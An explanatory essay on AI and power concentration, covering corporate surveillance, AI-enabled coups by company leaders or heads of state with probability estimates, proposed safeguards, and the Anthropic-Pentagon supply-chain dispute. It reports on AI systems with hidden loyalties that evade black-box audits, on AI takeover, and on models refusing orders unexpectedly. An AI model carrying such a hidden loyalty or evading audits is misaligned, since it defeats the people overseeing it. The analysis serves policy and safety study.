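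American companies used force on a smaller scale. From the 1860s Pennsylvania let railways, mines and mills employ their own police, and charged one dollar for each officer's commission. These officers evicted strikers and broke up meetings until the governor cancelled their commissions in 1931. In 1892 the Carnegie steel company sent about 300 armed agents of the Pinkerton detective agency to its mill at Homestead, near Pittsburgh. Strikers fought them, about ten people died, and the agents surrendered. The company reopened the mill with new workers only after the governor sent some 8,500 state soldiers.

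Companies have also spied on people. A Senate committee found that General Motors paid detective agencies nearly $1 million between 1934 and 1936, largely to watch trade unionists. AI makes this kind of monitoring cheap too. In 2022 the owner of Madison Square Garden used facial recognition to turn away lawyers whose firms were suing it, including a mother taking a group of Girl Scouts to a Christmas show. Being banned from a theatre is a minor harm compared with prison, but a ban by a dominant employer or bank would be much more serious.

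### Who supplies the tools

Companies built many of the systems that states now use for surveillance. Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC* reports that the app's matching software comes from NEC, a Japanese company. Quintin (2026), in *ICE Is Going on a Surveillance Shopping Spree*, calls the surveillance industry a key enabler of human rights violations and thinks its data will always tempt anti-democratic forces. The FBI can buy advertising data about people's movements only because companies found it profitable to collect and sell.

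The trade also helps the sellers. Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese firms produced about ten more software products, an increase of nearly half, in the two years after their first police contract in a prefecture with recent unrest. Some of these products were for commercial customers, and the firms became about three times as likely to start exporting. The market abroad is large. Global Voices' *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship* (2026) cites a finding that 11 African governments had spent more than $2 billion on AI surveillance.

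A supplier can refuse to let its models be used for surveillance, as Anthropic did for domestic mass surveillance. It can also monitor how customers use its products. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) reports that OpenAI banned accounts that had used ChatGPT to debug a tool for monitoring social media. The users' promotional material described sending the results to Chinese embassies and to agents watching protests abroad. But these measures achieve little if customers can switch to a willing rival or run a downloaded model on their own computers.

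The companies therefore share the blame, although the state makes the arrests. A law could separate the companies from the state by forbidding agencies to buy data they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. The House of Representatives passed such a bill in April 2024, but the Senate did not pass it.

### Where the state is weak

When a state is weak, private armed groups can coerce its people. In Haiti, gangs controlled about 85 per cent of the capital in 2024, and violence killed more than 5,600 people that year, according to the UN. Haitians have more to fear from these gangs, which also tax them and block the roads, than from government surveillance. Cheap drones and facial recognition could make such gangs stronger, and a government would not deprive them of these tools by giving up AI itself.

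El Salvador shows why people need a state strong enough to control gangs and courts that can restrain that state. Its murder rate exceeded 100 per 100,000 people in 2015, when gangs extorted money from much of the country. The rate had already fallen steeply when the government declared a state of emergency in 2022, and by 2024 it was about 2. The police detained more than 80,000 people, often on weak evidence, and the president has admitted that thousands were innocent. Many Salvadorans feel much safer, but anyone the police wrongly suspect now has little protection.

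### Whether democracies are different

Some evidence suggests that mature democracies use these tools differently. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,636 international deals for surveillance AI. China was the largest exporter with 250, followed by the United States with 215. Autocracies and weak democracies bought more from China in years of unrest, and their political institutions tended to decline at the same time. Mature democracies did not buy more in such years, and the study found no damage to their elections when they imported Chinese systems. The purchases may be a symptom of growing repression rather than its cause, but either way the type of government seems to matter.

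Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared six systems in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, including Xinjiang's platform, British facial-recognition vans and American number-plate readers. They expected large differences between regimes but found many of the same features in democracies and autocracies, such as police use of data that other offices had collected and human checks that staff ignored. Because they chose systems already suspected of enabling repression and did not measure how much harm each one did, their findings show that democracies build similar tools but don't establish that they treat people equally badly.

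Courts can make a large difference to what happens after a government uses surveillance against people, but Uyghurs in Xinjiang have no independent court to turn to. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Russia for using facial recognition to find and arrest a peaceful protester on the Moscow metro, but Russia had already left the court's jurisdiction. The Human Rights Foundation's *HRF's AI for Individual Rights Newsletter* reports that activists in India have gone to court over police vans that scanned crowds at youth protests.

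Courts may also defer to the government when a country is frightened. The US Supreme Court upheld the removal of Japanese Americans in 1944 and repudiated that decision only in 2018. An essay in New Humanist warns that fear of AI itself could lead democracies to adopt emergency powers that outlast the fear. Tokson proposes setting limits before a crisis. He would let police search stored video after a serious crime, but forbid software to look for offences by itself, because it could find grounds to arrest almost anyone. The cameras would remain in place under such a rule, so a later government could repeal it and immediately begin to use them this way.

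## Seizing power: company leaders and heads of state

Almost everyone who has seized a country needed many other people to help, or at least to stand aside. In an AI-enabled coup, AI would take the place of those people. A company leader or a head of state could attempt one, but with different advantages and obstacles.

### Why coups have needed supporters

Political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 attempted coups between 1950 and 2010, about half of them successful. Established democracies have had very few. In an August 2025 interview on the podcast AXRP (episode 46), Tom Davidson of Forethought explains coups with a theory from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers do not want to fight one another, so each tries to end up on the winning side. Plotters therefore have to convince the army that they have already won. They take a radio station and a few important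 buildings, announce that senior generals support them, and hope that nobody contradicts them.

This can work even on soldiers who dislike the plotters. Suppose an officer loses 10 points for ending up on the losing side and 4 for betraying the government. If the coup succeeds with probability *p*, an officer who resists loses 10*p* points on average, and one who joins loses 10(1 − *p*) + 4. Officers who join lose less once *p* is above 0.7. So even if every officer prefers the government, the army can still change sides if each officer thinks the others have.

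A government can use the same logic to defeat a coup. In April 1961, four retired French generals seized Algiers to stop President Charles de Gaulle from giving up Algeria. De Gaulle broadcast an order forbidding soldiers to obey them. Conscripts heard it on their transistor radios, and many refused to cooperate with the generals. The coup collapsed within days.

Elected leaders can also overthrow a constitution by removing the limits on their power one at a time. Davidson calls this an executive coup and gives Venezuela as the best example. Hugo Chávez led a failed military coup there in 1992, won the presidency in 1998 and later filled the supreme court with allies. He still depended on supporters, and when opponents removed him in April 2002, loyal soldiers brought him back within two days.

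Leaders without such support can fail quickly. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers to parliament. Commanders later testified that he had told them to drag lawmakers out, which he denied. Many soldiers held back, and the lawmakers voted against martial law within three hours. The constitutional court removed Yoon the following April. Robots given such an order would have cleared the chamber, unless someone had built them to refuse.

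Officials, taxpayers and workers also limit what a ruler can do, because a country cannot function without them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that states and economies have served human interests only because they needed human participation. If AI did the work and taxes on AI companies funded the government, a strike or a tax revolt would achieve little. Governments that rely on oil revenue already tend to be less accountable.

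### The three risk factors

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), which Davidson wrote with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, identifies three ways AI could make coups easier. All three require AI that is better than the best human experts at tasks such as strategy, hacking and weapons design, and no system was that capable at the time.

The first is open loyalty, in which AI systems obey one leader and everyone knows it. A head of state could demand this of military robots by arguing that soldiers already take orders from their commander-in-chief. During a crisis with a rival power, anyone who asked for more safeguards would seem to be delaying the country's defence. The alternatives are also hard to define. An AI that obeys both the law and the president needs a rule for when the two conflict, and lawyers often disagree about what the law requires.

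Openly loyal AI would matter in government offices too, because it would replace officials who might refuse an order or carry it out slowly. A president with unlimited AI labour could also investigate every opponent for every minor offence. *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025) similarly argues that human limitations constrained earlier expansions of presidential power in the United States, and that AI eliminates those constraints.

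An AI system with a hidden loyalty appears to serve the organisation that uses it but secretly serves someone else. Forethought considers the leaders of AI companies most likely to create such a system, since they control how AI is made, though an official or a foreign government might also try. *AI Integrity* (2026) warns that executives may face unprecedented temptation when AI suddenly becomes much more capable, and cites frauds at Theranos, Volkswagen and Enron as evidence of what unaccountable power can lead to.

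The remaining factor is exclusive access, which means that a few people can use AI far more capable than anyone else's. Rising costs could leave fewer companies at the frontier, and restrictions on dangerous models could limit their use to fewer people inside each company. Forethought estimates that by 2030 a company could afford to run millions or even billions of copies of a human-level system around the clock. A small group with that workforce might plan better than its opponents, break into their computers or develop new weapons. Until now, raising a private army has required recruiting thousands of people over several years, which the government would have noticed.

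These factors can strengthen one another. A president with exclusive access to a brilliant AI political adviser could ask it how to persuade the legislature to accept loyal military robots. Davidson thinks that controlling 10 per cent of a robot army could be enough for a plotter to seize power if the other 90 per cent did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

### The two routes compared

| | Company leader | Head of state |
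|---|---|---|
| Open loyalty | Possible inside the company, but no army would knowingly accept it | Can claim it as the army's lawful commander |
| Hidden loyalty | Needed to control the army, and ruinous if anyone finds it | Possible but seldom necessary |
| Exclusive access | Has it by default | Has to buy it, demand it or take it |
| Force available at the start | None | Army, police and intelligence agencies |
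| Main opponent | The company's own government | Courts, legislators, officials and reluctant officers |

A company's leaders already have models that nobody outside the company can use. Cotra (2026) argues in *Could a company overpower nations?* that an intelligence explosion could turn the few months that now separate the leading companies into an enormous difference in ability. The army and police might then be unable to defend themselves against the leading company's AI without that company's help.

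Companies are far from having the resources to seize power from a strong state. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, no company earns as much as 1 per cent of the world's income, while the richest country earns up to a quarter. Companies have helped to overthrow governments before, but mostly in countries much poorer than their own. In 1911 the American banana trader Sam Zemurray paid for an armed expedition that helped to return Manuel Bonilla to power in Honduras, and Bonilla rewarded him with land and tax exemptions. A private force can fail against a strong state. In June 2023 the Russian mercenary company Wagner marched towards Moscow but gave up within a day. Its leader, Yevgeny Prigozhin, died in a plane crash two months later.

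In an interview, Daniel Filan asked Davidson why arms manufacturers had never used their own fighter jets to take power. Davidson answered that the jets need pilots, who train with the air force and are committed to the law. Armies also buy from several manufacturers, which would all have to join the plot. Autonomous weapons would remove the need for pilots, and if a single company's AI designed and controlled all the weapons, there would be no other manufacturers to win over.

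A president could seize power in public, while a company leader would still have to get disloyal systems into the army without anyone noticing. Davidson imagines a president who insists that military robots obey the commander-in-chief, overcomes the objections, and then slowly begins to ignore the courts. The robots might never have to shoot anyone, because if they sent protesters home, everyone would realise that nobody could stop the president. The plan wouldn't require a superhuman strategist. Davidson thinks the spirit of the US Constitution is clearly against such an army, but he isn't confident that its text forbids one.

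A president's difficulty is getting the AI, since private companies build it. The government could buy ordinary military systems and ask for them to be loyal to the president, but to get exclusive access it would have to interfere substantially in how a company develops and shares its models. Davidson is less sure that exclusive access would be enough for a coup by itself. A president would most likely use it to find a way to get loyal systems into the army.

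Company leaders and heads of state could also seize power together. The company would supply the AI, and the head of state would supply legal authority and protect the company from investigation. But each would have to trust the other not to take full control after the coup succeeded.

### Putting numbers on the danger

Davidson estimated a 10 per cent chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States, but called the number "very made up". The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, which introduces another interview with him, gives the same figure for the next 30 years. He thinks AI itself is about as likely to take over.

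Davidson considers parts of the story likely. He expects very few companies to build superintelligent AI, and he expects their leaders to use it to gain a little more influence. His example is Elon Musk, whom he accuses of changing the instructions of the chatbot Grok so that it promotes Musk's political views. He is much less sure that an executive would do something as extreme as hiding a loyalty in an AI system, or that it would work. If each of these two steps has a 40 per cent chance, the chance of both is

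0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, or 16 per cent.

Davidson treats this as roughly in line with his 10 per cent. Small changes in the guesses alter the result a lot. Two steps at 30 per cent give 9 per cent overall, and two at 50 per cent give 25 per cent.

Both doubtful steps concern a company leader, so Davidson suggested, thinking aloud, that his figure might be too low and that he should perhaps add the chances of the company and executive routes. If each had a 16 per cent chance, the sum would be 32 per cent. If they were independent, the chance of at least one coup would be 1 − 0.84², or about 29 per cent. But they are probably not independent, because a president might take control of a company's AI out of fear of the company, which would make a company coup less likely and an executive coup more likely.

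*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a November post from Forethought's newsletter, gives a newer estimate, broken down by route. It puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at 23 per cent. Most of that risk involves a head of government. The two most likely routes are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI and a democratic leader joining forces with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only a company leader are less likely, at about 8 per cent in total, mainly because the company's own government could see the danger coming and has the means to stop it.

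The 23 per cent figure covers the whole world and assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers want. Davidson's figure covers one country and assumes neither, so the difference does not show that the danger has more than doubled since his interview. Both figures rest largely on personal judgement. The comparison between routes is more useful than the totals because people can check the reason behind it. A company starts under the power of a government, while a head of government already has that power.

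### Why autocracies face the greater executive risk

Davidson thinks an executive coup is more likely in countries such as China and Russia, where the ruler has already completed at least half of the steps. The courts and legislature are weak, so few people could stop the ruler from giving the army loyal machines. In a hypothetical coup that takes two steps with a 40 per cent chance each, a ruler who has already completed one step has a 40 per cent chance of success, compared with 16 per cent for a ruler who has completed neither.

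Even dictators who don't face free elections depend on generals and officials who can turn against them. The political scientist Milan Svolik examined 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, and found that insiders had overthrown 205 of them. An army of loyal machines would protect a dictator from this danger, and a dictator whose AI also ran the country might never have to give up power.

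Foreign companies could refuse to sell such a ruler advanced AI, or sell only versions that will not help concentrate power. Davidson expects this to gain time at most, since China will probably develop powerful systems and sell them to other autocracies. He admits the problem sometimes feels hopeless to him.

A coup in the United States could nevertheless do more damage abroad. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) suggests that the best way to take over the world might be to start with a coup in the country that leads in AI. While power in that country stays divided, its companies compete to sell AI to foreigners at reasonable prices, and many of its voters and politicians want good relations with allies. A dictator could order the companies to sell less and charge far more.

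### What could stop the plotters

Building a hidden loyalty into a model is technically difficult, and Davidson thinks the AI of 2025 was too unreliable for a company to get away with it easily. The company could also be caught years later if someone invented a better test and tried it on an old copy of the model. Even a company with a disloyal model would not automatically control the army. Armed forces use hundreds of different systems, other contractors check the designs, and security officers already look for foreign tampering. An executive coup avoids most of these problems, but it needs machines that can replace soldiers, and no army has enough of them yet.

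Filan suggested that plotters would also fear their own AI, because an AI that can hide its loyalty to them from the army might also be hiding another loyalty from them. A chief executive who is 95 per cent sure that the system is loyal would still be taking a one in 20 chance of handing the country to an AI with its own aims. The heads of AI companies already live very comfortably, so they have less reason to take that risk.

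Davidson was only partly persuaded, because a company that sells an AI system to the army has already accepted some risk that the system is not what it seems, and giving it a secret loyalty might not increase that risk much. He conceded that plotters would have to spread their AI through the army faster than their competitors did, which a company worried about its AI would avoid. The break-ins of 2026 gave companies more reason to worry about what their agents might do.

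This fear should restrain a president too, but only if it is strong enough. A president who wrongly believed the robots were loyal could stage a successful coup and then lose power to the robots. Progress in making AI obedient would also remove one reason for plotters to hesitate, unless people used the same progress to make AI obey the law.

Employees are another obstacle, because a company could not tell its whole staff about a planned coup and expect them to keep quiet. This protection weakens as AI takes over their work, since employees can only report what they see. In September 2026 Anthropic said that AI "leads" more than a quarter of its research and development, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Trump’s AI stance is politically toxic*. People still lead most of the work.

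Some critics think the theory of company coups focuses on the wrong culprit. One reader of Cotra's essay replied that the government was much more likely to nationalise AI companies, partly or fully, than to lose power to one. The executive branch might then decide whom the most advanced AI obeys. This fits the view that most of the risk involves heads of government, and it makes company coups look less urgent.

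Other critics accept the danger but think AI takeover matters more, because a hostile AI might destroy all of the future's value while a human dictator might leave most of it intact. If a coup is a tenth as bad as AI takeover, a policy that makes coups 5 percentage points more likely and AI takeover 1 point less likely does more good than harm. Davidson and colleagues reject the assumption that a coup would be much less bad, and Davidson has argued that one person taking over the world might be even worse than AI doing so. Nobody can reliably measure how bad either would be, but a coup a tenth as bad as losing the whole future would still be one of the worst events in history.

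A last criticism is that power could become concentrated without a coup. In a December 2025 interview with Qureshi, Hadshar warned that a small elite could gradually gain control over the world's political and economic decisions without deliberately seizing power. Laws and armies guard against sudden, illegal acts, so they may do little to stop a gradual shift in which each step is legal.

### What the models of 2026 changed

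Davidson gave his estimate before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in spring 2026. Mythos could find and exploit software flaws by itself, and Anthropic initially limited access to its staff, a few customers and the partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for repairing important software. The partners included Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase.

People disagree about what this means for coups. With a model like Mythos, a group would need fewer skilled people to disrupt a government's computers at a critical moment, and one company decided which organisations could use the model to protect themselves. But the defenders got it before most attackers did, and rivals soon match new abilities. Although Mythos did not give any army loyal machines, it made exclusive access a more immediate danger.

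By autumn more people were discussing extreme outcomes openly. The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive considers such dominance one of three possible results of superintelligence. In *AI #195*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in November that AI able to overthrow governments might arrive within a year if trends continued, but might not. Such AI would not make a coup inevitable, because a coup also requires someone willing to attempt it and institutions too weak to resist.

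Events in 2026 also showed that governments want control over AI. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, call the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon a warning shot for the concentration of power. The year's evidence therefore does not favour one route to seizing power over the other. Better models and AI-led research strengthen company leaders, while a government that insists on fewer restrictions gets closer to having AI that is loyal to it.

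### Which safeguards block which route

Forethought and Cotra propose several safeguards, which differ in how well they work against each kind of plotter.

| Safeguard | Against a company leader | Against a head of state |
|---|---|---|
| Several suppliers | Strong, since one disloyal system cannot control the army | Weak, since the head of state can give every supplier's machines the same order |
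| AI that follows the law | Weak unless audits confirm it | Strong while the law is clear and the courts are independent |
| Audits for hidden loyalty | Strong if auditors see the training data | Weak, since open loyalty leaves nothing to find |
| Shared access | Strong, since it reduces the company's lead | Moderate, since opponents get good advice but no control over the army |
| Divided command | Weak, since a hidden loyalty bypasses the chain of command | Strong, since no single person can order a coup |

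An army with several AI suppliers can use their systems to check one another. Davidson suggests that one company's AI could control a robot while another company's AI could shut it down. If each system had an independent 5 per cent chance of a hidden loyalty, the chance that both had one would be only 0.25 per cent, and they would also have to serve the same plotter to act together. The benefit would disappear if both suppliers used a third company's AI to build their systems. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) compares this safeguard to the old practice of dividing a country's armed forces so that no one branch can seize power alone. It adds that the division is useful only if no single coalition can disable every means of recovery. A head of state who commands all the forces may be able to disable them all.

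For the same reason, Davidson would rather have several regulated companies than one national project. But he thinks a national project carefully designed to prevent coups could be safer than the arrangements of 2025, when little restrained either company leaders or the president.

AI that follows the law would do most to stop a president with a robot army, because the robots would refuse illegal orders. Forethought also considers a stricter rule that would never allow autonomous weapons to fire on the country's own citizens, leaving human soldiers to deal with any rebellion. That would bring back the hesitation among soldiers that helped to save South Korea's parliament.

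However, the law can be unclear when it matters most. Filan joked that he was only 90 per cent sure the US Air Force is constitutional, because the Constitution mentions only an army and a navy. Davidson suggested that AI could predict how Supreme Court judges would rule if they were acting reasonably and in good faith. Without that condition, a president could fill the court with allies and the AI would follow their rulings.

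Machines could also follow the law too strictly. The United States exists because colonists illegally broke away from Britain, and an AI army that obeyed British law would have stopped them. Davidson took this objection seriously, and pointed out that a country automating its army has to decide in advance what the machines will do in a constitutional crisis, because their instructions will determine the outcome.

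A company might only pretend to have built law-following AI, and audits are a way to catch this. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) found that auditors who could only question a model from outside detected few hidden loyalties, while checks of the training data worked much better. Auditors would therefore need far more access than an ordinary customer gets, but the American safety accord of September 2026 did not require companies to give it. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, notes that the accord left audits to the companies' own boards and gave no public authority the right to receive reports. The promise in December to hire external auditors may help, depending on what the companies let them see.

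Sharing access gives other people AI about as good as the plotters'. Cotra would require companies to offer for sale any model they use internally. That would end a company's secret lead, but it would also put dangerous models on the market. Forethought would share each capability more or less widely depending on how dangerous it is. It would share strategic advice widely, including with every political party, and give hacking tools first to the people who protect critical systems. It would keep military research restricted, with oversight from several branches of government. On this view, giving only one person access is the most dangerous option, because nobody else could detect or resist misuse.

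Dividing command of the army's machines is a direct safeguard against a president seizing power. Different officers could each control a small group of machines, so that a large operation would still need many people's consent. Alternatively, each major order could require the approval of several senior officials, and a court could have the power to veto it. Either rule would slow the army down, which generals might accept in peacetime but resist in a war.

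A determined leader could try to remove all these safeguards first. Forethought replies that many people who would seize power if it were easy would not work for years to make it possible. Some safeguards also have powerful defenders, such as legislators who would lose their access to AI without them. A head of state allied with the leading company would be the hardest to stop, because the government could buy from that company alone and excuse it from audits. Legislators would then need a law on divided command that the president could not suspend, and AI from another supplier to help them detect violations.

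## When governments try to take control of private AI

A company that sells AI to an army can refuse to let the army use it in certain ways. Anthropic did this in early 2026, and the US government declared the company a risk to national security. Two courts have since issued opposite rulings on the government's response. Their opinions are the best evidence so far of how much a democratic government can demand from a private AI developer.

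### The two uses Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes more than a year of good relations in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 gave it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and attack computer systems, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons fire without human involvement.

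That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said Claude was not yet reliable enough to control weapons, where a mistake could kill people. He also argued that AI had made possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law offered Americans little protection.

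Relations worsened after American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) cites press reports that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir, a military contractor, about Claude's role in the operation. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led the negotiations, wrote that this made him doubt whether Anthropic would keep its software working. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use of Claude.

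On 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would either declare it a supply chain risk or use the 1950 Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. The Pentagon was threatening to treat Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as an essential supplier. Amodei publicly refused on the 26th. He had already offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

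At 3.47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. On 3 March he designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. According to the law firm Jones Walker, one, from 2018, covers purchasing across the federal government, while the other is narrower and covers the Pentagon's own supply chain. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

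Anthropic sued on 9 March. It had to use two courts because challenges under the 2018 law go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. Judge Lin, in San Francisco, suspended the measures before her on 26 March. The D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation on 8 April. The appeals court weighed a private company's financial losses against the danger of judges managing military purchases during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

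Anthropic told Lin that it might lose billions of dollars in 2026 under the full set of measures, and more than 100 business customers had asked what the measures meant for them. Few companies could refuse a government that can impose losses this large.

### Why the courts disagreed

On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the designation under the 2018 law, and Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion.

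| Question | Lin | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Which measures did the court review? | The president's ban, Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings, and the designation under the narrower law | The designation under the 2018 law |
| What counts as a supply chain risk? | Sabotage or subversion by an adversary | Manipulation of a product by anyone, whatever the motive |
| Could Anthropic interfere with Claude? | No, once the Pentagon had installed it | Yes, when training each new version |
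| Why did the government act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Did the lack of advance notice matter? | Yes, it violated the company's rights | No, because Anthropic got a hearing afterwards |

Much of the disagreement comes from the wording of the two laws. The narrower law covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and Congress passed it with foreign attackers in mind. The 2018 law refers to "any person" who might "manipulate" a product. The D.C. Circuit accepted that Anthropic had good intentions but held that they were irrelevant under this wording. It said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law.

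The courts also considered different kinds of interference. Michael's original memo warned of hidden "backdoors" and of Anthropic disabling Claude in the middle of a battle. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic could do so. An installed model does not change by itself, and Anthropic cannot alter it or see what the military asks it. The government then argued instead that Anthropic could build its own moral views into the next version. The D.C. Circuit found this persuasive because the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority on the "deeply sobering prospect" of a constrained model shutting down and causing an operation to fail.

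That reasoning covers every AI company, since all of them train new versions and none can fully predict how a model will behave. The government conceded to Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings nobody can inspect, but said a lack of trust set Anthropic apart. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in the D.C. Circuit, thought "manipulate" should mean something deceitful because the law lists it beside words such as "sabotage". She warned that, under the majority's reading, the next supplier will have to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk the same label. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a trade association for technology companies, makes a similar complaint about uncertainty for contractors.

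The two courts contradict each other on motive. The D.C. Circuit noted that Anthropic had called for AI regulation for years, and that the Pentagon acted only when the company refused the contract term. Lin relied on Hegseth's accusations of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling" against Anthropic, and on a memo in which Michael wrote that the risk had grown because the company was talking to the press. She also noted that Anthropic's two restrictions had been in force for years without anyone at the Pentagon calling them a security risk.

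Both courts could be partly right, because they were judging different measures. A wish to avoid unreliable suppliers can explain why the Pentagon removed Claude from its own systems, but not why a company that makes army boots should have to stop using Claude for its accounts. Lin's case against that wider ban is strong, while the case against the Pentagon removing Claude from its own systems depends much more on how one reads the 2018 law.

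Lin's ruling protects companies less than it may seem to. In *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (Guariglia, 2026), the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group that supported Anthropic, notes that she did not decide whether a company's limits on the use of its technology are protected speech. She protected Anthropic's public criticism. A company that refused the same uses without speaking publicly would have a weaker claim.

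The designation under the 2018 law remains in force for now, but Lin's order blocks the wider bans. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports Anthropic's complaint that an American company had received less procedural protection than alleged foreign terrorist organisations. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (2026) predicted that it would agree to rehear the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Further appeals could take years.

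### Who should decide

Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons company Anduril, defended the Pentagon on democratic grounds, asking whether elected leaders or corporate executives should regulate the military. Even a harmless-looking term, such as a ban on targeting innocent civilians, requires someone to decide who counts as a civilian. If the supplier decides, it has a say in military operations that no voter gave it. Luckey's worry is supported by Michael's testimony that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them for permission to make an exception to either restriction, which would leave commanders waiting for a company's answer.

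Sam Altman of OpenAI also thinks elected governments should outrank companies, though he said that enforcing the designation against Anthropic would be bad for the industry and the country. OpenAI itself accepted a contract allowing "all lawful purposes", but said that existing law, its safety software and its staff would prevent much the same uses that Anthropic had refused. In a leaked memo to employees, Amodei called these protections "safety theater". If they work, the Pentagon accepted roughly the same limits from OpenAI that it had punished Anthropic for requesting, but if they don't, OpenAI only appears to have kept the restrictions.

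Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, has compared exporting advanced chips to selling nuclear weapons. In *Anthropic and Alignment* (2026), Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter *Stratechery*, replied that no government would let a private company that had built nuclear weapons set the terms of their use. He argued that a state that gave way would be allowing a rival power to grow inside its borders. On this view, Anthropic brought the conflict on itself, because the more powerful it says AI will become, the more reason a state has to take control of it.

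Thompson's argument is a good prediction of how governments will behave, and Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act fits it well, but it is weaker as a justification. The American state includes courts and legislators as well as a president, and a court ruled against the president. Nuclear weapons are also a poor analogy for a product that millions of people use to write emails and code. A government could reasonably take control of a system that could defeat its army, but Claude could not do that in early 2026.

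Anthropic's defenders reply that refusing to sell something is different from governing. Amodei wrote that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions. Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, called the government's response "attempted corporate murder". He accepted that the Pentagon could cancel the contract, but thought trying to destroy a company over its terms threatened private property in general. He joined one of many outside briefs filed in the D.C. Circuit. Others came from 149 former judges, former heads of the armed services, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google. The court's docket shows only one outside brief for the government.

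### Refusing a use and imposing one

A company that can keep its product out of a particular use has a veto over that use, but it can't necessarily impose a use by making the government or the public do something they had not chosen. Luckey treats the veto as though it were the power to impose. Anthropic's restrictions were promises in a contract, and the company had no technical means of enforcing them on the military. The Pentagon could have bought its AI from another company, and Hegseth told Amodei that it had many other suppliers.

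An AI company's power to veto a military use of its model depends on how good the alternatives are. Suppose the best model's work on a military task is worth 100 units and the next best model's is worth 90. If the leading company refuses, the army loses 10 units. If the next best model's work is worth only 20, the army loses 80 and may have to abandon the task. The same happens if all the leading companies refuse at once. A few executives would then be setting military policy without giving an order. Competition between suppliers, which Adam Thierer defends for other reasons, therefore also protects elected governments.

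A veto is more dangerous when it is secret. An army can plan around a restriction in a contract, but not around a model that unexpectedly refuses an order during a battle. This risk was the D.C. Circuit's strongest point, but excluding the supplier is not the only possible remedy. Lin found that the Pentagon and its cloud providers already test each new version before approving it, and the government did not explain in its evidence why such tests would miss a hidden change. They might miss some, since auditors find hidden loyalties hard to detect from outside, but that would be true of any supplier's model.

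Governments also have both powers. They use a veto when they decline to buy Claude, and they impose their will on people who have not agreed when they compel a company to supply it or forbid other companies to deal with that company. Lin's order leaves the Pentagon free to choose its supplier but removes the wider punishment. This seems a sensible limit in peacetime, although a government might justly compel a supplier in a war for survival, as the United States did with many factories in the 1940s.

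The argument for elected authority also depends on someone in government examining the uses a company would have refused. The Pentagon has a council for responsible AI, but Bot Mutiny reports that, according to Congress's auditors, it did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. By February 2026 the Pentagon had filled only three of its ten authorised posts for responsible AI work. If Congress itself set limits on how the military uses AI, they would bind every supplier and every defence secretary, and no company would need to decide which uses are ethical.

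### Proposals for public ownership

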